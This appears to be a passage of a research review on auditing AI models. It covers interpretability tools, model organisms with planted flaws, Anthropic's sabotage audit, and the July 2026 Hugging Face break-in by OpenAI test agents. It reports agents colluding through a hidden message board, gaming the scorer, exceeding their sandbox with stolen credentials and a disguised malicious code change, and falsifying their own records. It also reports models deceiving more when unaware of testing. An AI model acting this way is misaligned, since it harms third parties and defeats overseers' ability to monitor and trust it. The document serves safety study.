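Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

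In other runs, the tool distracted the investigator from more useful work. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with no extra tool. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the tool, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

The investigator also sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For models that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the solutions were real. Petri's summaries of another model described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

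The investigator could be very effective when it followed up on a clue. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On the document-trained model with the milder training, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which had displayed features about AI governance, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with text completion and scaffolding. None of the white-box tools helped with a different model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. User sampling with scaffolding succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

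A stronger investigator might narrow this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But people, too, often drew the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence when they watched clips of game-playing agents.

### When a model's explanation is true, false or missing

An auditor may not need to look inside a model that will explain its own behaviour truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether models gave truthful explanations. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten stated facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

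Suppose the hidden rule depends on a car's horsepower and age. A model trained to explain itself truthfully would give those as its reasons, while one trained to explain itself falsely would follow the same rule but cite, say, colour and brand. The remaining models were not trained to explain themselves.

An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one tool's output for the same ten cases, and had to predict its other decisions. Zhong and colleagues derive a limit on how much a white-box tool can help:

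0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the set of observed decisions, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new case and Y is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. I is the information the tool adds about the new decision, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, I is 0 and the tool can't improve accuracy. If the tool adds 0.01 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points.

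The agent's average accuracy was:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refined form of attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
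| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when its explanation was truthful, but a false explanation made the agent slightly less accurate than no explanation. Gradient attribution, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input, helped in all three cases. The other white-box tools made almost no difference. The averages have a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the benefit from RelP is fairly clear, but the smaller differences are not.

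Zhong and colleagues also analysed what each tool's scores reflected. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, so RelP was picking up what decided the answer. The same factor accounted for only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Another 47% depended on which fact was being scored, so the logit lens was mostly picking up what the question was about.

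Even RelP had limited practical value. When the rule used four facts, the agent was right only 57% to 61% of the time, whatever tool it had. Always giving the more common answer could have scored about as well, because the rules were balanced to keep that answer to at most 60% of cases. RelP did help the agent name the right facts, raising its score from 34% without a tool to 57%, but the agent still couldn't work out how the facts combined. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as the agent with RelP. However, the program was told in advance that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

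A model that won't confess to a behaviour in conversation may still disclose it in another format. Text completion exploited this in AuditBench, where black-box tools did best even though the models rarely confessed, so the result need not contradict Pando's. AuditBench didn't test RelP, the most successful white-box method in Pando, so we don't know whether it would have helped with the models that revealed least.

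### How realistic the planted flaws are

Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that planting the flaw can damage the model in other ways and distort tests of auditing tools.

They examined 80 of Pando's models and found that training had reduced their chat quality to 86% of the base model's score. Another language model could also easily tell the trained models' written reasoning from the base model's. At least one trained model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The absence of an explanation in Pando may therefore be partly a side effect of training a model to answer with a single word.

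Wang and colleagues used a less damaging method, DPO, to retrain the 80 models to prefer the answer the rule required over the wrong one. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor results in Pando might be partly due to damage to the models, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

They also tried blending a fine-tuned model with the original:

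W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

W₀ stands for the original model's weights, W₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and q for the share of the fine-tuning that remains. For one model with a planted medical bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 barely changed the strength of the bias but made the model more like the original in other respects. When q was 0.6 or lower, the bias was too weak to count as planted.

Each medical model had one of three biases: it diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten biased answers from a model, then questioned the model and could request the output of a white-box tool. Across 163 models, the agent was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering made the agent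 worse at identifying the age bias.

Black-box auditing worked much better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. A white-box tool revealed more about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality. So a developer can't correct for unrealistic models by adjusting the detection rate by a fixed amount.

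Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning for one narrow purpose leaves recognisable traces in a model's internal activity. They may also be harder to find, because researchers train the models to hide them. Nobody planted the CoinRun agents' habit of running right or KataGo's trouble with rings, or trained the agents to hide them. Flaws like these would make a more realistic test, but researchers can't produce them on demand, and they only know the right answer after somebody has found the flaw another way. The rates in AuditBench and Pando are therefore most useful for comparing tools and for showing that a tool can fail even under favourable conditions.

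### Internal analysis before a release

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two sound models for comparison. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts, which a human auditor had two hours to review.

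The auditor identified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs. The automated summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid them. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

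This result is encouraging, and including the two sound models made the test better than one with only flawed models. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and the audit relied on their behaviour rather than their internal activity. The audit shows that Anthropic's process can catch an obvious problem, but not how often it would catch a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends.

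Internal analysis might help with that kind of model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a real assessment that used such analysis. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with features labelled, for example, "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradient attribution to find which features affected the model's output. A related summary, *Section 4a*, reports that features linked to concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active when the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. The assessment found no coherent harmful goal but concluded that the remaining risks were not negligible.

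In another experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then behaved deceptively more often, and the increase was larger than in recent earlier models. Like removing the saw feature in CoinRun, this intervention gives stronger evidence of what the activity does than a label would. The result suggests that the model is less honest when it doesn't recognise a test than ordinary tests indicated, although the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model.

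The labelled features warrant more caution. In Pando, choosing sparse autoencoder features by gradient attribution gave the auditing agent no measurable advantage, though the models were far smaller and the task was different. The reported features were also active during actions that an observer could already recognise as rule-breaking without them. They may help explain those actions, but they don't show how often the same analysis would expose a flaw that had not yet affected the model's behaviour.

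## Reading agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in

Unlike an audit before release, which looks for faults that may not exist, an investigation after an accident starts from known damage and looks for the cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators had a kind of evidence that a game-playing agent such as KataGo doesn't provide.

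In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them left one another messages on an internal server, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with reduced safeguards.

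Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, when it found that they held credentials Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both published reports on 26 August.

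### What the investigators could read

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the agents' message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions, the results and its written reasoning.

Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged 3 million, one person reading full time would need about 100 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

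Choosing which transcripts to read mattered as much as reading them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the agents behind only three. OpenAI later found six, and a larger check suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

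OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. METR repeated its test with another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. Given that result, agents missing from the transcripts could still have written almost 5% of the messages, but this set supports conclusions far better than the first.

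METR learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records only after it examined the larger set of transcripts.

### Why the agents wanted the scorer

METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in mainly wanted to learn how the scorer, the program that would mark their attempts, worked. Fortune (2026) gave the more obvious explanation in July, reporting that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report also says that they tried to find solutions online.

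METR's explanation begins with tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them get around this check.

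The agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. A log of their actions alone would hardly have revealed this belief.

METR used an AI classifier to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

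| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer and most also mentioned solutions or records, so these figures don't show which reason mattered most. When the classifier had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check the labels closely and notes that the two reasons were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of other runs to learn about the scorer.

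The agents' conduct before the attack is better evidence. METR estimates that most activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began was aimed at fooling the scorer or hiding how agents had obtained their flags. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help others learn how the scoring worked. An agent trying only to steal an answer would have had little reason to do this.

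OpenAI's figures also support the first part of METR's explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but failure at a task was still strongly linked to use of the board.

All this is good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread and fairly good evidence that it was the main motive. Telling a new group of agents how scoring works and seeing whether fewer of them attack would settle the matter, but nobody has reported such a test. METR could not have run it on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

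OpenAI did test a different change in preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for its coding product. Their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could then fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The result shows that the agents' working conditions strongly affected their behaviour, but it doesn't identify their motive.

### Reasoning that leaves something out

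METR found from the transcripts that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, which rules out the simple explanation that they misunderstood their instructions. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." Clearer instructions alone might not have stopped an agent that already knew it was breaking the rules.

Written reasoning like this is useful evidence when the agent admits to something in it and then acts accordingly. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence, because a language model's reasoning need not include everything that affects its actions, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview had suggested.

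METR's searches found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. The agents may have rarely considered it, or it may have influenced them without appearing in their reasoning. METR did not test which was true. It noted that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, which gives the models less incentive to make that reasoning look innocent.

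The records of actions weren't fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record show a false command or result. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR read.

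METR's dependence on AI readers is the most serious weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. They caught it making ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive.

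### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had records of similar behaviour before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating in the same way. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board by a different route, much as new attacks kept getting past KataGo's defences.

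OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's automated monitoring of written reasoning had also focused on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs like these. In June, though, people had already found the important fact and still let the run continue.

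According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't include the monitoring's false alarm rate on ordinary runs.

### Tracing the behaviour back to training

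OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of rollouts from earlier training and tests to find out where the behaviour came from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

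OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common in training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The model had also trained while agents could use the earlier message board.

This is much closer to a diagnosis than a description of the attack would be, because it identifies rewards that OpenAI can remove. But it does not prove that those rewards caused the increase in cheating. The agents may instead have become more capable and noticed more opportunities to cheat. Training a second model without the faulty rewards would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

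METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Monitoring, pauses and safety cases

OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model it connects to tools, including during training and tests, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, such uncertainty was not a reason to stop.

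The monitoring will work only as long as models write down what matters. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, had become harder to monitor.

On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Further pauses in training followed in August and September.

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them for both development, including training, and deployment.

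The July incident is a good reason to apply them this early. An audit before release would not have examined the research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The risk process in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covered externally deployed models but only some internal uses.

A safety case for such a run would need evidence that the agents can't escape their test environment, or that staff would detect and stop them if they did. Each part needs its own evidence. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of serious incidents but staff stop only half of the runs it flags. Staff would then stop about 48% of the incidents, so improving the response would help much more than improving the monitor.

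Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as training went on, so evidence collected at the start of a run might no longer apply by the end. A developer would also have to repeat the tests during training and be prepared to stop training if the results no longer supported the case.
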